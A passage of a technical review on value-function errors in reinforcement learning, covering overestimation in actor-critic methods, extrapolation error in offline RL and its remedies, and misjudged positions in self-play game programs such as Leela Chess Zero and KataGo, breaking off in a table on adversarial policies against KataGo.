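In actor-critic methods, the actor moves towards actions the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that this also causes overestimation. They compared a small policy step along the critic's gradient with one along the true gradient. The first step raises the critic's estimate at least as much as the second, but raises the true value no more. So if the critic's average estimate for the second policy is at least that policy's true value, the same holds for the first policy. On two simulated walking robots, estimates averaged over 10,000 states were clearly above the returns the policy achieved in 1,000 episodes.

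Fujimoto and colleagues ran a further experiment that separated the effect of policy training from that of bootstrapping. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged at every target-network update speed they tried, but when the policy learned from the current estimates, the value estimates diverged if the target network changed quickly.

Double DQN's remedy worked poorly here because the policy changes slowly, which keeps the current and target networks very similar. Two separately trained critics worked better but did not eliminate the overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two critics in the target:

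target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

If both critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 and the choice of a′ does not depend on those errors, the minimum is too low by 0.56 on average. If a′ is instead the action Q₁ rates highest among ten equally good actions, Q₁ is usually the higher of the two estimates, and the minimum is too low by only about 0.05 on average. Taking the minimum therefore underestimates most when the policy's choice depends least on the critic's errors. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation to overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less.

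The full method, TD3, also updates the policy less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action in the target. The noise makes the learner average over nearby actions, which helps flatten narrow peaks that the policy could exploit. The table shows average scores over ten runs on four simulated robots, and every version in it includes the delayed updates and the noise.

| Critic target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
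|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No correction | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Taking the minimum raised the score almost fivefold on the four-legged Ant but slightly lowered it on HalfCheetah. Double DQN scored highest on HalfCheetah even though it overestimated values more, so less bias does not always produce a better policy.

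### How much pessimism?

When an agent collects its own data, underestimates can be harder to correct than overestimates. The policy tends to choose an overestimated action, and the results can then bring the estimate down. It rarely tries an action with a low estimate, so it gathers little experience that could correct the error. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed to earlier evidence that using the minimum of two critics' estimates leads to poor exploration for this reason.

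They treated the minimum as one setting of an adjustable penalty. For any two estimates,

min(Q₁, Q₂) = average of Q₁ and Q₂ − β|Q₁ − Q₂|, with β = 0.5.

For example, estimates of 10 and 14 have an average of 12 and a gap of 4, so the result is 10. A smaller β makes the estimate less pessimistic. The same kind of penalty works for larger ensembles if it uses the average gap between pairs of critics.

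Cetin and Celiktutan measured the bias in two simple variants of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used method that also takes the lower of two critics' estimates, with ten runs of each variant. The bias varied between tasks, between stages of training and even between runs that differed only in random seed, so no fixed β could keep it near zero. Their method adjusts β during training, raising it when the targets, which use the policy's own actions, are higher on average than the estimates for recorded actions. On a simulated humanoid, it reached a score of 5,000 in fewer than 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than SAC. The adjustment assumes that the estimates for recorded actions are right on average, but Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias in the targets can spread to those estimates.

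Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, obtained gains by adding pessimism. They took the lowest critic's estimate and subtracted a further penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. On six simulated robots, the best of four penalty strengths improved the average score by 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC, and the other three also improved it. But they used five runs per setting and averaged the best score from each run. Taking the best score also selects the highest of several noisy measurements, so it favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. The result does not contradict Cetin and Celiktutan, since a penalty can raise the average score even if the ideal penalty differs between tasks.

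Larger ensembles can also reduce the noise. If ten critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the bias from choosing among ten equally good actions falls from 1.54 to 0.49. However, critics trained on the same data tend to share errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between critics, the bias is still 1.14 with ten critics, and adding more can't reduce it below about 1.09. A penalty for disagreement doesn't correct the shared part of the error. If all the critics overrate an action by the same amount, that error doesn't increase the penalty, and the policy still moves towards the action.

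## What happens when a policy is optimised against a value function trained on fixed data?

An agent that keeps acting in its environment will try the actions its critic overrates, and the worse-than-predicted results then enter its training data and help correct the critic. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, so it lacks this correction, but the critic must still estimate the value of actions that the dataset does not contain.

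Suppose a warehouse robot always turned left when it reached a state s′, and turning left is worth 5. Turning right is worth 2, but the log has no example of it. The critic is a neural network, so it produces an estimate for turning right anyway, say 9. Training then goes wrong step by step:

1. The policy moves towards the action with the highest estimate, so it turns right at s′.
2. An earlier state s leads to s′ without an immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, the TD target at s is now 0.99 × 9 = 8.91.
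3. The critic fits this target closely. Its TD error at s is small, although a robot that turns right at s′ earns only 1.98 from s.
4. Estimates for the states before s rise in turn, and the policy starts to steer towards s.

A robot that could still act would turn right, receive 2 and lower its estimate. In the log, nothing ever contradicts the 9.

A persistent error in the network's guesses can also accumulate through the targets, as the selection bias did in the previous section. Suppose a recorded action earns nothing and leads back to the same state, and the network always rates some unrecorded action 1 higher. With γ = 0.99, the recorded action's estimate settles at 99, although its true value is 0. More copies of the recorded transition would average out ordinary noise but would not correct this error.

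Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. Its main source is missing data. A related source is randomness in the environment, because a few recorded outcomes may estimate the average poorly. Another is a training loss that gives most weight to actions common in the data instead of those the new policy prefers.

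### Learners that did worse than their data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. One DDPG agent controlled the robot and collected data, and a second learned from the data without acting. They compared three kinds of log:

- Everything the first agent experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety.
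- The first agent's experience as it arrived, so both agents trained on the same data at the same time.
- A million transitions from a fully trained expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. The shared log gives the clearest comparison, because the agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in that the first agent's policy had produced the data. The second agent still did worse in every run, and its value estimates were unstable while the first agent's stayed steady. When trained on the expert's data, the second agent quickly began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

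*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern with Soft Actor-Critic on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy trained on expert data earned negative returns, while its value estimates were positive and very large. Adding more expert data did not close the gap, which rules out overfitting to a small sample as the cause.

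They described how the error spreads with a recursion. If ζₖ is the total error after k rounds of Q-learning and δₖ is the error in fitting the latest targets, then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max_a′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)].

Training reduces the temporal-difference error δ only for recorded actions. The maximum covers all actions, so it can include a large error from an action that is not in the data.

If unrecorded actions cause the failure, a log of random behaviour should be safer to train on than a log of expert behaviour, because it contains every kind of action. Kumar and colleagues found that unmodified learners often did well on random data but failed on near-optimal data. An expert's log contains no mistakes, so training on it cannot correct an overestimate of a bad action's value.

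The problem also occurs with discrete actions. In 2019, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested existing methods on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of buttons. When trained on data from a single policy, these methods did worse than that policy.

### Keeping the policy near the data

The most direct remedy is to stop the policy from choosing unfamiliar actions. With a table of values, Q-learning can restrict the maximum in its target to actions recorded in the next state:

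target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over the actions a′ recorded in s′.

In the warehouse, the only recorded action at s′ is turning left, so the target at s is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, which is correct for a robot that turns left. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment with complete trajectories, this rule finds a policy that does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

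A robot with continuous readings almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a table does not work. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) instead trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the log. It draws n proposals aᵢ, lets a second network adjust each one by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest value:

π(s) = the adjusted action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q, where |ξ| ≤ Φ.

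BCQ imitates the logged behaviour when it uses one proposed action without adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals, n, and the limit on adjustments, Φ, increase. These two settings therefore control how strongly the policy is optimised against the value function. BCQ's training targets also combine the estimates of two critics, with more weight on the lower one.

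BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests. In one test, an expert acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert after training on only 100,000 transitions. Plain imitation did best on clean expert data, where there was little to improve.

Staying close to the log costs performance when the log is poor. Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of ten actions equally often, and one is worth 10 while the rest are worth 0. A policy with nearly the same probabilities earns about 1, although the log clearly shows which action is best. Kumar and colleagues therefore required only that the policy choose actions that the behaviour policy takes reasonably often, whatever their exact probabilities. Their method, BEAR, trains the policy to

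maximise E[min_j Q_j(s, a)] subject to MMD(recorded actions, policy's actions) ≤ 0.05.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two sets of samples. With only a few samples from each set, it mostly detects actions outside the recorded range and is less sensitive to differences in how often actions occur. On data from a half-trained policy, BEAR clearly beat BCQ, whose scores often stayed near those of plain imitation, but BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

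Kumar and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss from any such restriction. In simplified notation, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

γCδ/(1 − γ)² + m/(1 − γ).

C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, δ is the fitting error, and m is the value lost per step because the restriction excludes better actions. Permitting more actions raises C and lowers m. The first term grows faster with the horizon than the second, so straying from the data can do more damage in long tasks.

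The best compromise depends on the quality of the logged data, which may be unknown. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the leading methods and compared them on data ranging from random to expert. No method performed best on both random and expert data.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

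Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead of restricting the policy. It adds a penalty to the usual TD loss:

α E[log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)].

The first term is a smooth version of the highest estimate in the state. In the warehouse, with estimates of 5 for turning left and 9 for turning right, it equals 9.02, so the bracket is 4.02. A step to reduce the bracket pushes the estimate for turning right down and the estimate for turning left up, both with a strength of 0.98α. The TD loss keeps the estimate for turning left near its target but doesn't constrain the estimate for turning right, which falls. By the time that estimate reaches 0, the strength of the push has dropped below 0.01α. The policy can then follow the critic with less risk, because recorded actions have the highest estimates.

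A short argument shows why such pessimism is reasonable. Suppose each estimate Q̂(a) is within a known margin Γ(a) of the true value Q(a), with a wide margin for actions that the data covers poorly. The learner chooses the action â with the highest Q̂ − Γ, which is the highest guaranteed value. For every other action a,

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q(a) − 2Γ(a).

The chosen action â is therefore at most 2Γ(a) worse than any alternative a. This bound does not depend on Γ(â), the margin of the chosen action, so a huge error on an unfamiliar action can't mislead the learner. If the learner instead chose the action with the highest Q̂, the bound would be Γ(a) + Γ(â), and that rule favours actions with a large Γ. Over many steps, if the penalty enters every target, the learned policy falls short of another policy by at most the sum of 2Γ along that other policy's path. To compete with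 a good policy, the learner therefore needs data along that policy's path, but not about every possible action.

Suppose the margins in the warehouse are 0.5 for turning left and 10 for turning right. The guaranteed values are then 4.5 and −1, so the pessimistic robot turns left. If turning right is actually worth 8 and not 2, the robot gives up about 3 each time. The log would be the same in both cases, so no method could distinguish them using the log alone. The guarantee compares the robot with alternatives that the log covers well, and it provides little information about a better action that nobody recorded.

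The argument also assumes that the margins are known. A neural network does not provide them, and estimating them from disagreement between critics can miss errors that the critics share. CQL avoids calculating margins, but someone still has to choose α. If α is too low, some actions remain overrated, and if it is too high, the policy is little better than imitation.

### Learning only from recorded actions

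A learner can also avoid evaluating unrecorded actions while training the critic. The simplest way is to train the critic with Sarsa on the logged data, using the next recorded action in the target, and then improve the policy once. The critic therefore estimates the value of the behaviour policy.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested this one-step approach with several ways of improving the policy. One takes the best of M actions sampled from an imitation of the log. Another trains the policy to maximise

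E[Q(s, a)] − αD(policy, behaviour policy),

where D is a KL divergence. They also used this penalty in a version that repeatedly evaluated the latest policy and improved it, as most offline methods did. The table shows scores averaged over three simulated robots, on a scale where an expert gets about 100.

| Source of the data | One improvement | Repeated improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | 74.8 | 59.0 |
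| Half-trained policy and expert | 102.2 | 94.8 |
| Random policy | 6.9 | 10.4 |

Repeated improvement often began well and then collapsed, and it needed stronger penalties to remain stable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this partly to "iterative error exploitation", in which each new policy exploits errors in the current critic, and the next critic starts with those errors and trains on the same data. The random data were the exception, probably because they covered more actions and left more room for improvement. They recommend repeated improvement only for large datasets with good coverage.

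A single round of policy improvement can miss plans that need several better decisions in a row. Suppose the left path at a junction is worth 3, while the right path leads to a room where one recorded action in ten earns 10 and the others earn 0. The room is worth 1 under the behaviour policy, so the one-step learner goes left, although going right and then taking the best recorded action would earn 10.

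Implicit Q-learning (IQL) can find this plan without scoring an unrecorded action. It trains Q towards r + γV(s′) and trains V to minimise

E[|τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²]

over the recorded actions, where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. With τ = 0.9, an action better than V pulls V up with weight 0.9, and a worse one pulls it down with weight 0.1. In the room, the two pulls balance at V = 5, so IQL goes right. At τ = 0.5 it would give the one-step value of 1, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 10. A similar weighting of values learned from video mistook a lucky throw for a skilled one. IQL largely avoids that mistake because it knows the actions, so Q can average over the outcomes of each action before V favours the better ones. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes IQL as a one-step method too, since it trains its values without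 reference to the new policy.

### How hard can the policy push?

All these methods have a setting that controls how strongly the policy follows the critic. In TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3, the policy maximises

αQ(s, π(s)) − (squared distance between π(s) and the recorded action),

after scaling Q to a standard size. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied α over a wide range on nine datasets from three simulated robots. They also trained chains of policies. The first stays close to the recorded actions and supplies the actions in the critic's targets, and each later one moves a further step from the policy before it. Only the last policy controls the robot. With four policies, each takes a quarter of the total push. The table shows the average scores.

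| Policies in the chain | Weak push | Medium push | Strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

The top row shows over-optimisation. Dividing the optimisation across a chain of policies delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The table makes the four-policy chain look somewhat better than it should, because Choi and colleagues set the boundary between the medium and strong ranges where that chain's scores began to fall.

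Keeping each policy near the one before it does not seem to explain why the chain helps. In a control experiment that kept all the later policies near the first one instead, the average score was about the same. The chain may instead help because it uses one policy for the critic's targets and another to act. In the four-policy chain, the actions in the critic's targets were closer to the recorded actions than in TD3+BC, while the final policy's actions were further from them. The final policy can then exploit the critic's errors without feeding them back into training. Choi and colleagues did not measure whether the critic was more accurate, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

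### Is the value function to blame?

A good critic does not guarantee a good policy. The learner still has to turn the values into behaviour, which researchers call policy extraction, and the policy has to work in states that the log does not contain. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argue that these two stages often limit performance more than the values do. They varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. They compared three extraction methods:

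- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions with weight e^(αA), where A is the action's advantage.
- DDPG+BC moves the policy up the critic's gradient and adds an imitation term, much like TD3+BC.
- The sampling method draws N actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest Q.

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings, often by a wide margin. On a walking robot with varied but poor data, policies extracted from the same IQL critic scored 99 with AWR, 140 with sampling and 191 with DDPG+BC. The choice of extraction method usually mattered more than the choice of value learning method. The exception was a large maze with rare rewards and long routes, which fits the earlier evidence that value errors build up over long horizons.

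AWR only reweights the recorded actions, so it cannot go far beyond them. It can also waste data. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so a few transitions dominate training and the policy overfits to them. DDPG+BC avoids both limits and can move towards better actions near the recorded ones.

To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues trained policies offline with IQL, continued training them in the environment, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the online training brought the policy closer to the expert in the states the policy visited. The gap hardly changed in states from the fixed dataset, where the offline policies were already about as good as they would become. In another test, data from experts with noisy actions often gave better results than cleaner data because the noise led to a wider range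 of states.

They also tried adjusting each action while the robot was running:

a ← a + β∇_aQ(s, a).

This follows the critic more closely, and it improved performance on many tasks. The result is compatible with the experiments on extrapolation error because the two sets of experiments used different critics. Park and colleagues used only critics whose training never involved the learned policy, so an overestimated action value could mislead the policy but could not enter the critic's training targets. They also tuned the extraction strength separately for each setting. Their results show that a critic trained without this feedback loop can often support more optimisation than AWR applies, but not that a critic trained within the loop can.

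When an offline learner fails, its critic may not be the cause, because policies trained without a value function can fail too. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) trained robot policies by imitation alone, using an unlimited supply of scripted demonstrations that resembled human ones. The policies received the same information about the robot and its surroundings, but with some inputs scaled differently. They had almost the same error on demonstrations, yet their success rates differed greatly. On one task, error in the states that the policies reached themselves was a better indicator of success than error on held-out demonstrations. This supports the emphasis on unfamiliar states, although this measure can count a different action as an error even when it works equally well.

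The same distinctions matter for evaluators trained on video. Ma and colleagues' towel-folding robot used VIP's reward only to weight recorded steps for imitation, as AWR does, so it did not test what happens when a policy searches freely for high VIP scores. Their planner searched more freely, but it tried each sequence of actions in a simulator. VIP therefore only had to score images of the simulated results, and no bootstrapped target depended on the planner's choices. The TimeRewarder experiments are a closer test because they trained policies on a progress reward learned from video. The good results in all three cases show that video-trained evaluators can usefully guide robots, but they are weaker evidence about a critic that must predict the results of unrecorded actions and then learn from its own predictions.

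### When practice follows offline training

When a policy trained on old data is given a little live practice to improve it, its performance often falls as soon as the practice begins. The policy moves into states and actions that the old data covered poorly, and the critic's errors there influence the policy before new data can correct them. If a robot is doing real work at the time, this drop can cancel the benefit of the offline training, even if the policy later recovers.

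Missing data may not be the whole explanation. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) report that performance in two environments still fell after offline training on datasets large enough to learn an optimal policy. They suggest that practice has to move the network's parameters through a region where performance is poor to reach better ones. To test this, they measured the performance of mixtures of the parameters from before and after practice. On two tasks where existing methods suffered a drop, the mixtures did worse than the offline policy. On a third task, three of the four methods showed no such dip, and the same three began practice without a drop. This pattern fits the hypothesis but does not prove that the low region causes the drop, because training need not follow the straight line between the two sets of parameters.

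Their method, SMAC, adds a term to the critic's loss:

κ‖∇_aQ(s, a) − α(s)g(s, a)‖².

Here g estimates the direction in which recorded actions become more common, giving more weight to those from successful episodes. Away from the data, the critic's values therefore rise towards recorded actions. This is a kind of pessimism, but unlike a uniform penalty it also gives the policy a direction to move in. Soft Actor-Critic produces a similar shape at its optimum, so practice with that method should have to undo less of what the critic has learned. On all six tasks, SMAC's performance did not drop when practice began. On four of them, its total shortfall from the best policy during practice was 34% to 58% smaller than the best rival's. SMAC also uses a different optimisation algorithm to stabilise training, so the added term may not account for the whole gain.

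Practice corrects overestimates once the policy acts on them, but it can leave underestimates in place. Suppose action A is worth 5 and action B is worth 8, but the agent estimates A correctly and B at 3. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it chooses A and receives 5, as it expected. Its TD errors are zero, so its estimates don't change and it never tries B. Pessimistic offline training is designed to create such underestimates, because the data don't show which unrecorded actions are good.

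Occasional random actions can reveal B if the agent has only a few actions to choose from. On a robot with six motors, if a better action requires each motor's command to fall within the right tenth of its range, a random action succeeds about once in a million tries. A neural network may raise its estimate for B after good results from similar actions, but only if the agent tries those actions.

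## Do evaluators trained by self-play hold up against search and hostile opponents?

Self-play has produced programs that play chess and Go far better than any person, but their evaluators still misjudge some positions badly, and an opponent can learn to steer a game towards those positions. These errors remain even though self-play seems to avoid the main difficulty of offline learning by letting a program keep producing new games with correct results.

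### What the value networks learn from

Only some of these programs bootstrap, meaning that their training targets include their own estimates of later positions. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, did this with TD(λ). DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, trains its value network on the final results of its games. Its successor MuZero uses bootstrapped n-step targets in Atari games. KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains its main value output on the final result and adds shorter-term targets.

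AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a value v and a set of move probabilities p. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, give its training loss as

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights,

where z is the result of the game and π(a) is the share of the search devoted to move a. The target for v is a Monte Carlo target, so bootstrapping cannot explain every failure of AlphaZero and its relatives.

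The result of a self-play game can be a misleading training target even when it is recorded correctly, because it shows only what happened when the program played itself. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If a position is a forced win but the program errs and loses 20% of its games from there, the average target is 0.6. If a position is lost but the program never finds the opponent's winning reply, every recorded result may be a win, and the network learns a value of 1. The evaluator also influences its own training data, since it guides the search that chooses the moves.

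### How search uses the estimates

AlphaZero and KataGo choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time:

1. Starting from the present position, the search moves down the tree. At each position it follows the move with the highest Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c sets the amount of exploration.
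2. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. If the game is over there, the search uses the real result.
3. The search adds this value to the average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

After many repetitions, the program usually plays the most visited move.

Search can correct a poor estimate by replacing it with estimates of later positions, which are often easier to judge, and with real results. Averaging also cancels some of the random error. But search visits moves with high estimates more often, so most of the search can go into an overrated move. In a puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed one favoured move and only 7.4% followed the move that begins the mate.

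### Comparisons with solved endgames

Endgames are one of the few places where a learned evaluator can be compared with exact values. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how retrograde analysis computes these values by working backwards from the end of the game. In chess, the method starts from every checkmate. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that the opponent has lost, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent has won. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Programmers have done this for all chess positions with up to seven pieces.

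Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested an early Leela Chess Zero network and a fully trained one on endgames with three and four pieces. They ran each network with and without a search of 400 simulations. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table combines their six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million positions.

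| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 0.83% |
| Fully trained | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Search removed more than 90% of the early network's mistakes and more than 98% of the trained network's. With search, the trained network made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames. Without search, the network made more mistakes at depths (the number of moves to mate) that few positions share, which suggests it had less practice with them.

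In some positions, however, a small search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one example, the network gave a probability of 35.6% to a pawn move that wins and 34.8% to a king move that only draws. Its value estimates favoured the king move, at 0.146 against 0.105, and the program chose it with up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 the program played the pawn move. Deeper search eventually corrected such errors in the endgames that Haque and colleagues analysed.

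Results in Go were less reassuring. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the program on 22 endgame problems in which perfect play wins by half a point, so a very small error loses the game. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with a search of 100 positions. As they increased the search in steps to 102,400 positions, the success rate rose and then fell. In a modified version of one problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after 1,600 positions and then switched to a losing one. It estimated a high chance of winning for both moves, so the search had little basis for choosing between them.

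With so few problems, the decline could depend on just a few positions. Husna and Müller also played KataGo against an exact solver from 126 winning positions, most of them easier, and KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games. Even so, more search did not reliably bring it closer to perfect play.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Researchers knew long before AlphaZero that deeper search can lead to worse decisions. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in infinitely many game trees, searching deeper with minimax makes the decision more and more random. Minimax assumes that each player picks the move with the best value for them, and it passes that value back up the tree.

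A small example shows how this happens. Suppose each position offers two moves, and a won position has exactly one winning move. An evaluator labels positions as won or lost for the player to move, and each label is independently wrong 5% of the time. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If the evaluator mislabels either of them, minimax wrongly returns a win, so the error rate for lost positions rises to 9.75%. In a won position the error rate falls slightly, to 4.75%, because minimax returns a loss only if the evaluator mislabels the position after the winning move and correctly labels the other. But won and lost positions alternate along the winning line, so as the search deepens, the larger error soon reaches won positions too.

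| Moves searched ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 9 | 65% |

A random choice would be right half the time. The evaluator is equally accurate at every depth, so the decline occurs only because the search selects its errors.

Most real games differ from this example in ways that help search. For instance, some lines of play end early, which gives the search exact values. In the example, error rates can at most double over two levels. If the search has exact values for more than about 29% of the positions at every level, this cancels the doubling, and errors shrink with depth. With twenty moves per position and still only one that wins, the threshold rises to about 78%. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a general result that a pathological tree stops being pathological if enough of its positions end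 the game. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, compared two evaluators in the same program. Deeper search worsened play when the evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

Real games also differ in that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A player with a large advantage usually keeps it after any of several moves, so a single wrong estimate matters less. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010), as summarised by Nguyen and Ramanujan, gives three conditions that make the problem worst: many moves per position, low similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluator with few distinct scores. The problem occurred in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

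The rule for combining estimates also matters. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited*, Nau treated each score as the probability that a position is a forced win and combined these probabilities instead of taking the highest or lowest score. This avoided the problem in the pathological games he tested and did about as well as minimax in the others.

The averaging in Monte Carlo tree search can cause a similar problem. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studied artificial games in which a fixed share of the alternatives to the best move, called the critical rate, turns a won position into a lost one. When every alternative did so, more search eventually made decisions worse, whatever the amount of exploration, number of moves per position or type of evaluator. At a critical rate of one half, the effect almost disappeared.

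They also proved that this can happen with a perfect evaluator if the search explores too evenly. Suppose again that each position offers two moves and only one preserves a win. Immediately after the first move, the good choice has led to a won position and the bad choice to a lost one, so the shares of positions won for the first player differ by 1. This difference halves with each further level, and ten levels further down it is about 0.001. An evenly spread search gives most weight to the deepest levels, where the difference has almost vanished. A search guided by an accurate policy explores much less evenly, which should reduce this effect.

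Chess contains positions of both types. In about 40% to 50% of the positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, a strong engine judged that more than nine in ten alternatives to the best move changed the result. They did not test whether more search makes a real program play worse in those positions.

### A correct move with the wrong value

Strong play can hide an inaccurate value function if search corrects most of its mistakes. Grupen and colleagues tested this in noughts and crosses, where they could compare AlphaZero's estimates with the exact value of every legal position. After 500,000 games of self-play, the program played optimally when it searched, but its value estimates were still wrong for many positions, including some won positions that it rated as lost with high confidence. Errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached.

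In some of these positions, the policy gave a winning move a high probability while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss allows this because it trains the two outputs separately and has no term that makes them agree. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the values into a second policy,

π_v(a|s) = exp v(s_a) / Σ_b exp v(s_b),

where s_a is the position after move a and the sum covers every legal move b. They then calculated the KL divergence of AlphaZero's policy from π_v.

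This measure is above zero even when the outputs agree completely. Suppose one of nine moves wins and the others lose, and the network gives them the correct values of 1 and −1. π_v then gives the winning move a probability of only 48%, so a policy that always plays it has a divergence of 0.73. Some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from the formula. The value errors are better evidence, because Grupen and colleagues checked them against exact answers.

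The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, makes two changes to training. The program uses π_v instead of the search to choose a random subset of its moves, which exposes errors in the values and takes it to new positions. For each position it stores, it also adds the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped version whose estimated value differs most from the original's. In noughts and crosses, this cut the average squared error on poorly covered positions from 1.44 to 0.64. AlphaZero trained from random starting positions had almost no large value errors, which supports the view that poor coverage caused such errors.

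For larger games, they made a trained AlphaZero play the move it rated lowest, to reach positions that normal self-play avoids. From 100,000 games each of 4×4 noughts and crosses and Connect Four, they collected endgame positions with a squared error above 1.

| Game | Badly judged positions | Average squared error, AlphaZero | Average squared error, VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 noughts and crosses | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
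| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

A program that rated a won position at about −0.62 would get an error of 2.63. However, the comparison favours VISA-VIS because Grupen and colleagues chose positions that AlphaZero had misjudged. A program with different weaknesses would probably do better on them even if it were no more accurate overall.

### An opponent that seeks out the errors

An opponent can learn to create positions that a program misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to do this against KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available at the time. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. KataGo did not learn from the games.

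The adversary trained much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's moves. This let it look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. An untrained adversary would almost never beat KataGo, so training started against early versions without search, then moved on to later versions and finally to versions with search.

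The first adversary needed only 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the protected program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The table shows the adversary's results at different amounts of search, measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move.

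| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
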